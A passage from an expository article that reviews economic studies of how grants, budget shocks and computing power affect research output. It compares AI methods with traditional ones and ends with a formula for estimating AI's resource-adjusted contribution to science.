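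A similar pattern appears in the US Air Force's competitions for small firms. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell summarizes her research, which found that firms that won open competitions patented more and attracted more investment, while winning a tightly specified competition had no measurable effect. But a Dutch study that Adda and colleagues cite found gains from thematic calls and none from an open one. If a new AI program is also more open than the program it replaces, part of its success may come from the openness.

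Results from other countries fall between the extremes. In Chile, grants raised the number of papers but not their quality. In Luxembourg, *The Long-Term Effect of Research Grants on the Scientific Output of University Professors* (2021) reports gains in line with one or two extra publications per grant, which disappeared about five years after the award.

### Energy grants to small firms

Money had a much larger effect on young companies. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, studied the department's share of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which gives firms up to $150,000 to test an idea and lets the winners compete for up to $1 million more. Officials rank the firms in each competition without knowing how many will win, and a separate office then sets the number. On average, about eleven firms apply and fewer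 than two win.

Howell used 5,021 ranked applications from 1995 to 2013 and measured patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. By this measure, winners of the first grant went on to have 2.5 times as many patents as firms that just missed it. A second statistical model, which uses logarithms, gives a gain of only about 30 percent. The estimates differ because the typical firm has no cited patents and a few firms have a great many, and the logarithm compresses those large values. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on a handful of very successful firms. Howell also could not tell whether the patents came from the projects that the grants had paid for.

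Rejected firms seem to have had few other sources of money. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early version of the research, found that a grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. Investors could see who had won but not the rankings, and the rankings did not predict success, so Howell doubts that investors took the award as a sign of quality. A more likely explanation is that firms spent the money on prototypes, which showed investors that the technology worked. Because the grant brought in further money, the 2.5-fold gain includes whatever firms did with that money too. A cost per patent based on the $150,000 alone would therefore be too low, while the NIH cost per paper is probably too high.

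Most of the gains went to firms with the least money of their own. Winners no more than two years old took out 12 times as many patents within three years as comparable losers. Howell found no reliable effect for firms ten or more years old. Each earlier award from the department reduced the effect of the next one by about 20 percent. She thinks the grants replace private investment at larger firms that win many awards.

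The larger follow-up grant bought less per dollar. It roughly doubled cited patents at best. That is probably an overestimate, because each competition had too few applicants for a comparison at the cutoff and the department may have picked the better firms. In 2012 the department spent $38 million on 257 first grants and $112 million on 111 follow-up grants. Howell calculates that spending all of the follow-up money on first grants would have funded about 750 more firms and increased the program's effect on patents about 2.5 times. She warns against treating this as a recommendation, since many firms may apply for the small grant only because it can lead to the large one. The example still shows that the marginal effect of research money can differ greatly from its average effect within a single program.

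### When officials overrule the scores

Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, argue that the cutoff design fits many funding programs badly. They examined NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1996 to 2008, the type of award for which Jacob and Lefgren had found a 20 percent gain. Staff at four institutes told them that program officers meet to argue for proposals that suit the institute's priorities, and that the director or a delegate then decides.

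To see how often institutes followed the scores, Ginther and Heggeness counted the awards in each of 701 institute funding rounds and placed the cutoff where it would have fallen if the institute had funded that many proposals in order of score. Institutes followed the scores exactly in 37.5 percent of the rounds, but these rounds were small and covered only about 11 percent of applications. Ginther and Heggeness considered the fuzzy version usable if an institute had departed from the scores in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Only 48 percent of applications were in rounds that met that standard.

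They also object that the cutoff can move. The budget office may find more money for a round with many strong proposals, and when few good ones arrive, it may save money for later rounds or other programs. If the office stretches the budget to fund an excellent applicant, that applicant ends up above the cutoff because of merit, and comparing applicants on either side is no longer fair.

The fuzzy method can handle much of the first problem. It compares everyone just inside the line with everyone just outside it, whether or not they got the money, so officials' favorites do not bias the result as long as crossing the line changes the chance of funding. The 10 percent limit is therefore stricter than the method requires. For fellowships, crossing the line raised the chance of an award by 34 percentage points, which is more than enough for the method.

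A moving cutoff is a more serious problem, but it should be detectable, because applicants just inside it would have better records from before the application. Jacob and Lefgren found no clear sign of this for fellowships. They did find a suspicious jump for research grants, but there the winners had worse earlier records. Ginther and Heggeness consider the method better suited to research grants, where officials have less discretion. Jacob and Lefgren had also dropped 5,089 research applications from institutes and years in which funding departed too often from the scores. The design is therefore sounder for research grants than for fellowships, but the check on earlier records is less reassuring.

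The objection is stronger against the Norwegian study. Adda and colleagues lacked full records of which panel had judged each proposal, so they inferred the cutoffs from the grades of the proposals that won. The Research Council's boards also weigh topic and other priorities, not only grades. Howell's study is the least exposed to the objection, because the officials who rank the firms don't set the number of awards.

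### Researchers far from the cutoff

These estimates apply only to applicants near the funding cutoff. Howell found that applicants' rank was unrelated to their later patents, so her result may apply more widely. In Norway, applicants above the cutoff published more the higher their grade, but better researchers may publish more with or without the grant.

The fuzzy version narrows the group further, to applicants whose funding depended on which side of the cutoff they landed. An NIH applicant who narrowly missed, revised the proposal and won the next year contributes nothing to the estimate, because they got the grant either way. The estimate comes from people who reapplied and failed or did not reapply. Some of them had weaker projects or money from elsewhere, so Jacob and Lefgren expect the effect on this group to be smaller than on all applicants near the cutoff. A study that used a cutoff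 to allocate an AI tool would have the same limitation.

Comparing winners with losers also misses the effects they have on each other. If a winner publishes a method that helps a rejected rival publish more, the gap between them narrows and the comparison understates the grant's benefit. But journals have limited space, so a winner's extra paper may displace a loser's, in which case the gap overstates what science as a whole gained.

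The comparison also leaves out the effect of having the program at all. One rejected researcher can turn to another funder, but if the NIH disappeared, its applicants could not all do so, because the other funders would have no more money than before. The whole budget could therefore have a large effect even if the effect at the cutoff is small. Measuring the effect of the whole budget requires a change in its total.

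## What happens when research budgets suddenly rise or fall

A change in a government's research budget affects thousands of laboratories at once. Laboratories then have little chance to find replacement funding, and the measured effect includes spillovers, the benefits that one laboratory's discoveries bring to others. Neither is true of a comparison between applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff.

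Budget changes are harder to study than cutoffs. Congress may give a field more money because the field is promising, in which case it would have produced more discoveries anyway. Economists therefore look for funding changes caused by a recession, a quirk in the funding rules or an unrelated budget fight.

### The 2009 stimulus at the NIH

In February 2009, Congress passed a stimulus package that gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of an annual budget of $25–30 billion. Some of the money went to proposals that reviewers had rated worthy but that had missed the funding cutoff. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared 2,790 of these projects with 9,866 that the NIH had funded from its regular budget under the same calls for proposals.

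The extra projects were weaker on average. Per dollar spent, their most-cited paper received about 14 percent fewer citations. They published about 9 percent fewer papers per dollar, a difference that could be due to chance, but for standard research grants the gap was 19 percent. They were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, and no more likely to publish nothing. If regular projects produced ten papers per million dollars, the extra ones would have produced eight or nine, so the marginal effect was slightly lower than the average effect.

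Park and colleagues found a similar or larger gap among projects that began in the same five months, so the extra projects' later start does not explain it. The gap nearly vanished when they accounted for team size, the researchers' recent grants and their institution's record. That result is less informative than it looks, because they measured team size by the number of authors on the resulting papers, and a project that publishes more will usually have more authors. They also compared funded projects only with each other, so the results show how the extra projects performed relative to the others, but not how many of their papers would have appeared without the stimulus.

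### Company patents that follow from NIH grants

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses a quirk in how the NIH ranks proposals to study what the agency's money does for a whole research area. It groups NIH grants from 1980 to 2005 into areas that combine a disease with a scientific approach, such as cancer and cell signaling. Each review committee ranks the proposals in its own science, and each institute then merges the rankings of many committees. An area can win or lose a few borderline grants because of how the rankings happen to merge, even if reviewers scored its proposals as highly as another area's.

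Azoulay and colleagues took the 25 proposals on either side of each institute's cutoff and assumed that a research area would normally win grants for half of its proposals in that band. An area with eight such proposals would normally win four grants, so if it won six, the two extra grants were a windfall of about $3.2 million at the average grant size. They then checked whether areas with windfalls later had more patents, holding review scores constant.

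An extra $10 million in windfall funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. The margin of error is wide, from roughly zero to 5.4. Estimates that use all changes in an area's funding, not only windfalls, are more precise and somewhat higher, at 3.2 to 3.7. The windfall estimate implies that 10 percent more money produces about 4 percent more patents, an elasticity of about 0.44.

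To test whether companies would have made the same inventions without the NIH, Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents in related areas, including those that cite no NIH-funded paper. The total rose with NIH funding, so public money had not merely displaced private research. About half of the resulting patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, so a study of only the targeted disease would have missed them.

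The count of 2.7 depends on how the analyst divides credit for each patent. A typical patent draws on research from several areas, and Azoulay and colleagues split the credit equally among them. Giving full credit to every area whose research a patent cites raises one of their estimates from 2.5 patents per $10 million to 18. Splitting the credit makes sense if one area's findings could have replaced another's, while full credit makes sense if the patent depended on all of them. The elasticity is nearly the same either way, so percentages are safer than counts for comparing the effects of money.

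The patents also took a long time to appear. Only about 20 percent of the grants from 1980–1985 had produced research cited in a patent within ten years, although the share was approaching 40 percent for grants from the early 1990s. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5 percent of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

### Cuts to federal programs

Babina, He and colleagues studied the opposite case, funding cuts, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*. They followed about 18,000 people paid by research grants at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They found 61 cases in which funding for a narrow federal program, such as one for cardiovascular research, fell by at least 40 percent in a year and later recovered. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the 1,300 people who had depended on those programs with 16,700 who had depended on programs without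 a large cut. The money usually came back within three years, so the cuts probably reflected budget politics rather than a loss of scientific promise. The two groups' funding had also moved in parallel before the cuts.

The average cut halved a program's budget. Federal funding for the affected researchers fell by 28 percent and stayed low after the program's budget had recovered. Their total funding fell by only 14 percent, partly because companies replaced some of the lost money. In fields that get any private money, it rose by 29 percent.

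Affected researchers published about 15 percent fewer papers, with a margin of error from 4 to 27 percent. Almost all of the loss was among faculty, and it was concentrated in basic research and highly cited papers. A 15 percent drop in papers after a 14 percent drop in funding implies an elasticity of about 1, ten times the figure implied by Jacob and Lefgren's estimate for NIH grants. The comparison is rough because the source of the money changed along with the amount, the publication data cover only biomedicine, and the year-by-year estimates are noisy.

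The cuts also reduced a researcher's yearly chance of working at a newly founded high-tech company by about 80 percent, although such moves are so rare that the true drop could be much smaller. The chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, so counting only patents would make the cuts look helpful, but the additional patents drew fewer citations and more often belonged to private firms. Babina and colleagues attribute these changes to company funding contracts, which usually give the sponsor broad rights to the results, while federal grants leave researchers free to publish or start a company.

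Such a gain in patents may be temporary, judging by the effects of a larger and more lasting cut. The Department of Defense was one of the main funders of American university research until 1970, but its funding then fell by nearly two thirds within a few years and never fully recovered. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, found that universities lost scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Many young scientists who had relied on military money moved to industry, where some patented more. In the most exposed technologies, defense patents that built on science rose at first and then went into a long decline. Babina and colleagues' data cover five years after each cut, which may be too short a period to show a similar reversal.

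### Grants that arrive late

Even a few months without money can disrupt a laboratory. The NIH's standard research grant lasts four or five years. Researchers must then apply to renew it, and the new money sometimes arrives late. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) compared laboratories whose renewal came more than 30 days late with those whose money arrived on time. Among laboratories with only one such grant, the delay cut spending by about half over the 16 months around the grant's expiry, and by more than 90 percent in the worst month. Laboratories with several grants kept spending steadily. The estimates were too imprecise to tell whether the delay affected publications.

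Effects on people were easier to detect. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked the staff of these laboratories to tax and census records. More than 20 percent of successful renewals from 2005 to 2018 arrived over 30 days late. In laboratories with a single grant, such a delay raised by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, the chance that a staff member would no longer work in the United States, and the effect lasted at least five years. Of those who stopped working in the country, about half seem to have left it for good, and most published less afterwards or not at all.

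The delays mostly hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, while faculty kept their jobs. Delays did not affect employment in laboratories with several grants, which is evidence that the lack of money caused the departures. Delays of more than 90 days were no worse than shorter ones.

The NIH eventually renewed every grant in this comparison, so the laboratories lost people only because of the timing. An elasticity can't describe this loss, because it implies that research returns to where it started once the money is restored.

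### Drugs and a 40 percent smaller NIH

The Trump administration's proposal to cut the NIH budget by nearly 40 percent prompted Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat to ask, in a 2025 article in *Science*, which modern drugs drew on grants that a 40 percent smaller NIH would not have made. They used the agency's priority lists from 1980 to 2007 to identify the lowest-ranked 40 percent of grants, which they called at risk (MIT News, *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*). They then searched the patents of 557 small-molecule drugs (chemical compounds, often taken as pills) that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. The counts come from the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

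| Link between a drug's patents and at-risk grants | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation of a paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51 percent |
| At least a quarter of citations go to such papers | 65 | 12 percent |
| Direct acknowledgment of an at-risk grant | 14 | 2.5 percent |

The 51 percent figure has received the most attention, but it is a weak measure of dependence. If 40 percent of NIH-funded papers come from at-risk grants, a patent that cites four NIH-funded papers at random has a 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87 percent chance of citing at least one from an at-risk grant. Of the 331 drugs with any citation of NIH-funded research, 286, or 86 percent, had a citation of research from an at-risk grant. This is about what we would expect if the low-ranked grants were as useful to drug companies as the others, but it doesn't show that half of the drugs would not exist without them.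 The researchers caution that a cited paper need not have been essential.

Without the grants, another laboratory might have made the same discovery a few years later, so a smaller NIH could have delayed some drugs rather than prevented them. On the other hand, the method leaves out vaccines, other biological drugs and medical devices, and it can't follow chains in which one discovery leads to another before a company files a patent. It also leaves out the scientists a smaller NIH would never have trained.

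### Returns across the whole economy

Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that results from one agency or program may not represent public research funding as a whole. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) estimated the effect of this funding on the whole American economy. They reviewed all the major postwar changes in the research budgets of the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation, and measured those that were largely unexpected and unlikely to be responses to economic or technological trends. Using data from 1948 to 2021, they tracked business productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

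Fieldhouse and Mertens found that after an unexpected increase in nondefense research money, productivity rose slowly, and the gain became clear only after 8 to 15 years. An increase that raised government R&D capital (the accumulated value of past research spending, after depreciation) by 1 percent eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent. Some of that gain came from the additional schools, universities and roads that states and cities built after such increases. Without the contribution of this infrastructure, the gain was about 0.11 percent.

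An elasticity of 0.11 is about as small as the one for NIH grants at the cutoff, but it applies to the output of the whole business economy. Government R&D capital has averaged 6.6 percent of GDP, so raising it by 1 percent costs 0.066 percent of GDP. If output then rises by 0.11 percent, the yearly return is 0.11 / 0.066, or about 170 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens themselves estimate a return of 140 to 210 percent a year for nondefense research, and they credit this research with at least a fifth of postwar productivity growth.

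These estimates are uncertain, partly because effects that take up to 15 years to appear leave room for only a few separate episodes in 74 years of data. Most of the extra money went to NASA, so the results depend heavily on the space race and may not apply to an increase in, say, the NIH budget. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no reliable gain from military research within 15 years, while other economists have found gains from it across many countries. Arnaud Dyèvre's work supports Fieldhouse and Mertens's main conclusion. Using patents and company data instead of budget history, he attributed about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth to the decline in public research.

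### The American cuts since 2025

The current disruption to American science funding is another shock of this kind, but it is too recent for researchers to have seen most of its effects. Congress approved $47.2 billion for the NIH in fiscal year 2026, but the White House was slow to release the money, according to The Analytical Scientist. The NIH supported over 2,700 fewer projects in fiscal 2025, a cut of about 15 percent, according to a Washington Post count published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the first half of fiscal 2026, the number of competitive grants was down by more than half from a year earlier.

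The number of grants has fallen much more than the budget. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH's institutes, told Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) that the agency now makes fewer grants and gives each one more money over more years. If a grant pays $500,000 a year for four years and the NIH sets aside all $2 million at the start, the same money will fund a quarter as many new grants in the first year as it would if the NIH paid yearly. The shortage should ease in later years, when the agency has fewer old grants to keep paying. But in Babina and colleagues' data, researchers' funding stayed low even after their programs had recovered.

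Part of the drop in the mid-year count may also be a delay. HealthDay reported that the health department partly blamed an earlier government shutdown and said the NIH would spend all its money. One institute, however, warned that it might leave up to $500 million unspent for lack of staff. Delays can also do damage. Science News' *Funding chaos may unravel decades of biomedical research* describes a tuberculosis researcher at Harvard whose grant the government never canceled. The NIH paid Harvard nothing from April to October 2025, and when the money was restored, the shutdown kept her from spending it.

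So far, these figures describe money and grants, not discoveries. If the earlier studies are a guide, laboratories will first spend less and lose staff. Publications should start to fall two or three years after the cuts, in 2027 or 2028, and any effect on drugs or productivity would take a decade or more. Most papers published in 2026 still rely on earlier grants, so a healthy count this year would not show that the cuts were harmless or that AI had made up for them.

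### Why whole-budget effects are larger

Replacement funding is much of the reason that comparing applicants just above and below a grant cutoff gives a different result from changing a whole budget. When a rejected applicant finds money elsewhere, that money usually would have gone to another applicant, so total science funding doesn't change. Suppose a grant lets a laboratory publish three papers it could not have written without money, but rejected laboratories find enough money elsewhere to publish 1.8 of those papers on average. The difference at the cutoff is then 1.2 papers. If the government closes the program and other funders have nothing extra to give, science loses all three papers for each grant.

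Spillovers widen the difference. If each grant's results also help other laboratories, both winners and losers, publish one more paper, the gap at the cutoff stays at 1.2 papers, but closing the program costs four papers per grant, more than three times as many. These numbers are invented, but Azoulay and colleagues' finding that half of the patents concern another disease suggests that real spillovers are large.

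The size of the whole research budget also affects how many people become scientists and stay in science. An established professor who loses one grant usually keeps the job, but a graduate student or technician may not. Studies of applicants near the funding cutoff mostly follow the applicants for a few years, so they miss the later work of people who left the applicants' laboratories. They also end long before public research affects the economy, which takes 8 to 15 years.

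But other factors reduce what a budget increase buys per dollar. The stimulus projects were weaker because the NIH had already picked the best proposals, and a larger expansion would have to fund proposals ranked even lower. A sudden increase can also run into a shortage of trained scientists. Babina and colleagues cite work by the economist Austan Goolsbee showing that part of the new money then raises the pay of existing researchers instead of funding more research. An increase spread over ten years, long enough to train new people, should therefore buy more science per dollar than one an agency must spend in two.

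## Computing power with and without AI

A larger research budget usually buys more computing. Some studies estimate how much the extra computing alone adds to research, and others compare AI with the older methods scientists would otherwise have used.

### The first computers on campus

American universities acquired their first digital computers between 1950 and 1970, when hardly any scientists used them for AI. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) records 2,200 installations at 184 universities. The machines were so expensive that similar universities got theirs years apart, often through a donation or a one-off grant. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I in 1952, and the University of Chicago received the same model as a gift in 1958. Until the late 1960s, most researchers could use only the computer at their own university.

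Computer users were more experienced than other researchers and received 4.3 times as many citations, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. Aldighieri and Malpassi instead used a triple-difference design. They measured how much each subject had relied on manual or mechanical calculation in 1940–1944. They then measured how far the calculation-heavy subjects pulled ahead of other subjects once a university had a computer, and subtracted how far they pulled ahead at universities still waiting for one. A university's general growth or a subject's nationwide boom can't distort this estimate.

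Ten years after a computer arrived, the calculation-heavy parts of the physical sciences were publishing about 15 percent more than the rest, and their papers drew about 22 percent more citations. In the social sciences the gains were 10 percent in papers and 32 percent in citations. These figures leave out any gain that all subjects shared. A simpler comparison between universities includes the shared gain, but it requires the stronger assumption that the universities would otherwise have grown alike. In that comparison, subjects that had relied heavily on calculation published 31 percent more papers, and those that had relied on it little published 17 percent more.

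Aldighieri and Malpassi think the gains came from problems that scientists already understood but could not compute. In 1922, for example, Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather by calculation, but nobody had a machine fast enough until about 1950. The first electronic computers worked roughly 1,000 times as fast as their mechanical predecessors. Even the subjects with the most to gain published only about a third more papers, so calculation was one of several bottlenecks.

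### Time on a supercomputer

HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reported on a Clemson University study that compared universities with and without one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Chemistry research was twice as efficient at universities that had one, and civil engineering was 35 percent more efficient. Computer science and economics showed no gain. Universities that can afford a supercomputer can usually afford much else that helps research, so the supercomputers may account for only part of the difference.

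*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) gets around this problem by studying XSEDE, a network of American supercomputers that the National Science Foundation funded until 2022. A committee judged how much computing time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so every quarter the program cut the recommended amounts by a formula. The only project features in the formula were the committee's recommendation and the share of the project's funding that came from the foundation. Two projects that matched on both could get different shares of what they needed, depending on how much everyone else had asked for that quarter, so part of the allocation depended on luck even without a lottery or a cutoff.

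Boudou and McKeon studied 711 projects from 2015 to 2022, which received 90 percent of their recommended computing time on average. Projects that got 10 percentage points more of their recommended time produced about 15 percent more papers. Going from 80 to 90 percent means 12.5 percent more computing, so the elasticity of papers with respect to computing is about 1.2. Over the wider range from 59 to 100 percent, it is about 0.9. Both are far higher than the 0.15 to 0.18 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for compute in computer vision, or the roughly 0.1 for NIH grants at the cutoff.

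The figure is high partly because these researchers had little chance of replacing the lost time, since their universities' own machines were usually too small. They already had staff, grants and software, so they lacked only computing time. The estimate probably doesn't apply well to a laboratory that is short of people or data. It may also be too high, because Boudou and McKeon counted only papers that credited XSEDE. A researcher who lost time on the network and wrote a different paper using another machine would appear to have produced less.

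With extra computing time, researchers also chose newer and less popular topics, and their least-cited papers received fewer citations than before. A 2026 dissertation that includes the study, *Technology commercialization, competition, and the direction of innovation*, describes this as a possible trade-off between exploring new ground and having an impact. Citations could therefore understate what compute adds.

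American export controls could in principle serve as another compute shock. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted. DeepSeek, for instance, built its V3 and R1 models with a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. No one seems to have estimated yet how much research the controls prevented. Even a good estimate would not separate the effect of AI from that of compute, because the controls limit access to both.

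### Research groups with more and fewer processors

AI research groups have vastly different numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run neural networks. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. For papers that reported the type and number of GPUs used, they calculated GPU capability by multiplying the number by the chip's peak speed. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 points in citation percentile among papers on the same topic from the same year. The top fifth of papers by capability accounted for 84 to 90 percent of all capability but only 27 to 32 percent of citations.

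*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines research on the large models that underlie systems such as chatbots. The median paper used four GPUs. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs and somewhat more strongly with their combined speed.

The real effect of compute is probably larger than these weak correlations suggest, because incomplete reporting of GPU use weakens the measured relationship. Only about 17 percent of the papers that Hao and colleagues checked gave the number of GPUs. In their survey, 46 percent of authors whose papers did give a number had used more than they reported, often for experiments that they left out.

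The samples also consist almost entirely of papers that a leading conference accepted. A group with two GPUs may need a better idea to get in than a group with 200. Compute would then give less of an advantage among accepted papers, even if it determined which groups got published. Most of these groups also work on a far smaller scale than AI companies do in their own research.

The results are compatible with the stronger link that Besiroglu and colleagues found in computer vision. Their study measured scores on fixed tests, which larger models tend to improve. Researchers also cite papers for new datasets, analyses and ideas that need little computing.

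### AI and supercomputing in the same paper

Few studies treat AI and large-scale computing as separate inputs across all of science. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) did so in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, using more than five million AI publications from 2000 to 2024 and over 200,000 that used a supercomputer. They classified a paper as AI research if its title, abstract or keywords contained one of 203 terms, such as "neural network". They identified supercomputer use by searching the acknowledgments, where researchers usually thank the center that gave them computing time. About 25,000 papers met both criteria.

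Their main result comes from a smaller sample of about 182,000 papers, all among the 1 percent most cited in their field and year. They estimated the probability that a paper had introduced a new term that later papers reused, holding constant factors such as team size, the authors' earlier citations, the journal's prestige, field and country. The predicted probability was about 5 percent for papers that used neither AI nor supercomputing, 7 to 8 percent for those that used only one, and 16 percent for those that used both.

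If the two effects added up, the combination would reach about 10 percent, so AI and supercomputing seem to strengthen each other. Using both rather than neither raises a laboratory's chance by 11 percentage points, but this gain can't be divided neatly between them. If the laboratory already uses a supercomputer, adding AI raises its chance by 8 or 9 points. If it starts with neither, adding AI raises the chance by only 2 or 3 points, and supercomputing then adds the other 8 or 9. AI's share of the gain is therefore about a quarter if it is added first and about three quarters if it is added second.

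Bianchini and colleagues claim only a correlation, because stronger researchers and elite institutions may simply adopt these tools first. Their controls for past citations and university rank account for some of this difference. But they have no data on budgets, and a team that can pay for AI specialists and win supercomputer time can probably also pay for better experiments. The combined group is also small, so the 16 percent is imprecise.

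The methods for detecting supercomputer and AI use are also imprecise. Checks at two universities showed that the search of acknowledgments found 62 to 70 percent of the papers that had used a supercomputer. The search did not count cloud services or a laboratory's own machines, so a paper in the "AI alone" group may have used a lot of computing power. The list of AI terms is broad and includes "image processing" and "virtual reality". With a strict list of 20 core terms, the extra gain from combining AI and supercomputing was smaller and could have been due to chance.

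New terms are also an imperfect sign of new ideas, because teams that build an AI model or a simulation program usually name it, and the name counts as a new term if others reuse it. But the combination also did better on four other measures of novelty, including one based on how much a paper's content differs from earlier work.

### When AI replaces an older method

Comparing two methods on the same task avoids much of this selection, since the same researchers run both. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, collected 2,507 comparisons from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025 in 27 disciplines. In 1,122 of them, a neural network replaced an older method. The older method came from traditional statistics in 825 cases and from scientific computing, such as simulations of fluids or molecules, in 297.

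Manso and colleagues sorted the comparisons into four classes, according to whether AI performed better or worse and used more or less computing. They counted a few ties in performance as better if AI used less computing and as worse if it used more.

| Result of replacing the older method with AI | Traditional statistics | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper ("win-win") | 13.9 percent | 41.1 percent |
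| Better but more expensive ("performance prioritization") | 59.6 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Worse but cheaper ("efficiency prioritization") | 2.8 percent | 44.8 percent |
| Worse and more expensive ("lose-lose") | 23.6 percent | 7.4 percent |

AI performed better than statistical methods in almost three quarters of the comparisons but used about ten times as much computing on average. That is often practical, since most statistical calculations need little computing. But the comparisons don't show how much of the gain would remain with equal computing, because the statistician could have used the extra computing to test more settings or combine more models.

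AI gave better results than scientific computing without AI in 48 percent of the comparisons, and on average it used about 1/600 as much computing power. The median reduction was 330-fold, but only 137 comparisons gave the numbers needed to calculate it. In one example, a neural network estimated the properties of gravitational waves about 10,000 times as fast as the standard method, but with an average error of 22 percent instead of 18. Results have improved since 2020, with AI doing better and using less computing power in about half of the comparisons.

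Even a 600-fold cut in the cost of simulation would give a project that spent 30 percent of its budget on simulation only about 1.4 times as much research per dollar, because its other costs would stay the same.

The saving also depends on which costs a paper counts. A network that imitates a simulation must first learn from the simulation's results, and researchers often leave out the cost of producing them and training the network. Suppose one simulation costs $100 and one run of the network costs 600 times less, about 17 cents. If the network needs 1,000 simulations to learn from and training it costs another $5,000, the team has spent $105,000 before the first useful run. It breaks even after about 1,050 runs. After 10,000 runs it has spent about $107,000 instead of the $1 million that simulations would have cost, so the saving is about 9-fold rather than 600-fold.

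Published comparisons can also leave out failures, because researchers who develop a network and find that it loses to the old method may never publish the result. Manso and colleagues tested one form of selective reporting, whether papers gave numerical costs more often when AI had performed better, and found no sign of it. However, only 10.8 percent of comparisons with numerical costs were "lose-lose", compared with 19.3 percent overall. Papers that describe costs only in words therefore tend to contain worse results for AI, and the average savings exclude them.

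These comparisons concern networks that replace a calculation. They don't measure what AI adds when it writes the code for a simulation or chooses which one to run. Results were better in the 79 cases where researchers kept the old method and used AI to improve part of it, and 70 percent of those were classed as "win-win".

### Weak baselines

The older method in a comparison may also be a poor one. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics faster. Of the 82 articles it found that compared speed with a standard numerical method, 76 reported that machine learning was faster. In 60 of those 76, or 79 percent, the comparison was unfair to the standard method.

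McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often compare a fast, approximate network with the very accurate simulation that produced its training data, but a simulation can be fast and approximate too. In a typical three-dimensional flow simulation, doubling the grid spacing leaves an eighth as many points and allows time steps twice as long, so the run needs 2⁴ = 16 times less computation. Making the spacing five times as large reduces the computation by a factor of 5⁴ = 625. A network that needs 600 times less computation but is less accurate may therefore have no advantage over a simulation on a coarser grid.

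Their second rule is to compare the network with an efficient numerical method. For the same equation, the best methods can be orders of magnitude faster than poor ones, and choosing well takes expertise that machine learning researchers may lack. A network that would lose to an efficient method can look like a "win-win", both faster and more accurate, when compared with an old method that no specialist would have chosen.

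To see how much weak baselines mattered, McGreivy and Hakim reran the comparisons from ten articles, most of them highly cited, with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original in nine of the ten, and it beat the machine learning method in seven. Articles with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller gains. The review covers only one area of physics, and the reviewers themselves judged which methods were efficient, although they gave an article the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

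Manso and colleagues used the baselines reported in the papers, so their averages include any weak ones. If the simulations in their collection were typically 100 times slower than necessary, the 600-fold saving would shrink to sixfold. Nobody has checked all 297 comparisons, and the share of weak baselines probably differs between fields. In the group of physical sciences that includes fluid dynamics, AI gave better results with less computing in only 22 percent of cases. It did so in 38 percent of cases in the earth and space sciences, although it was compared with nearly the same mix of statistics and simulation. The earth and space sciences include weather forecasting, where baselines are hard to beat because forecasting centers have refined their simulations for decades. Manso and colleagues cite AI weather models that match or beat the leading ones and take far less computing to run.

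## A baseline for what the same resources would have produced

The studies of grants, budget changes and computing can be used to estimate what an AI project's resources would have produced without AI. The estimate is a range, because the studies give different figures for how much research an extra dollar buys. The estimate of AI's contribution is therefore also a range, which can run from a clear gain to a loss.

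### The calculation

The procedure has four steps.

1. List everything the AI project used and everything the comparison project used, price both lists in the same way, and divide the AI project's total by the other to get the resource ratio R.
2. Choose the baseline that fits the decision at hand.
3. Take a low, a middle and a high elasticity from studies of that kind of baseline, and raise R to the power of each. This gives the output to expect without AI, relative to the comparison project.
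4. Divide the actual output ratio Q by each of these results.

As a formula, with e for the elasticity:

resource-adjusted effect = Q / R^e

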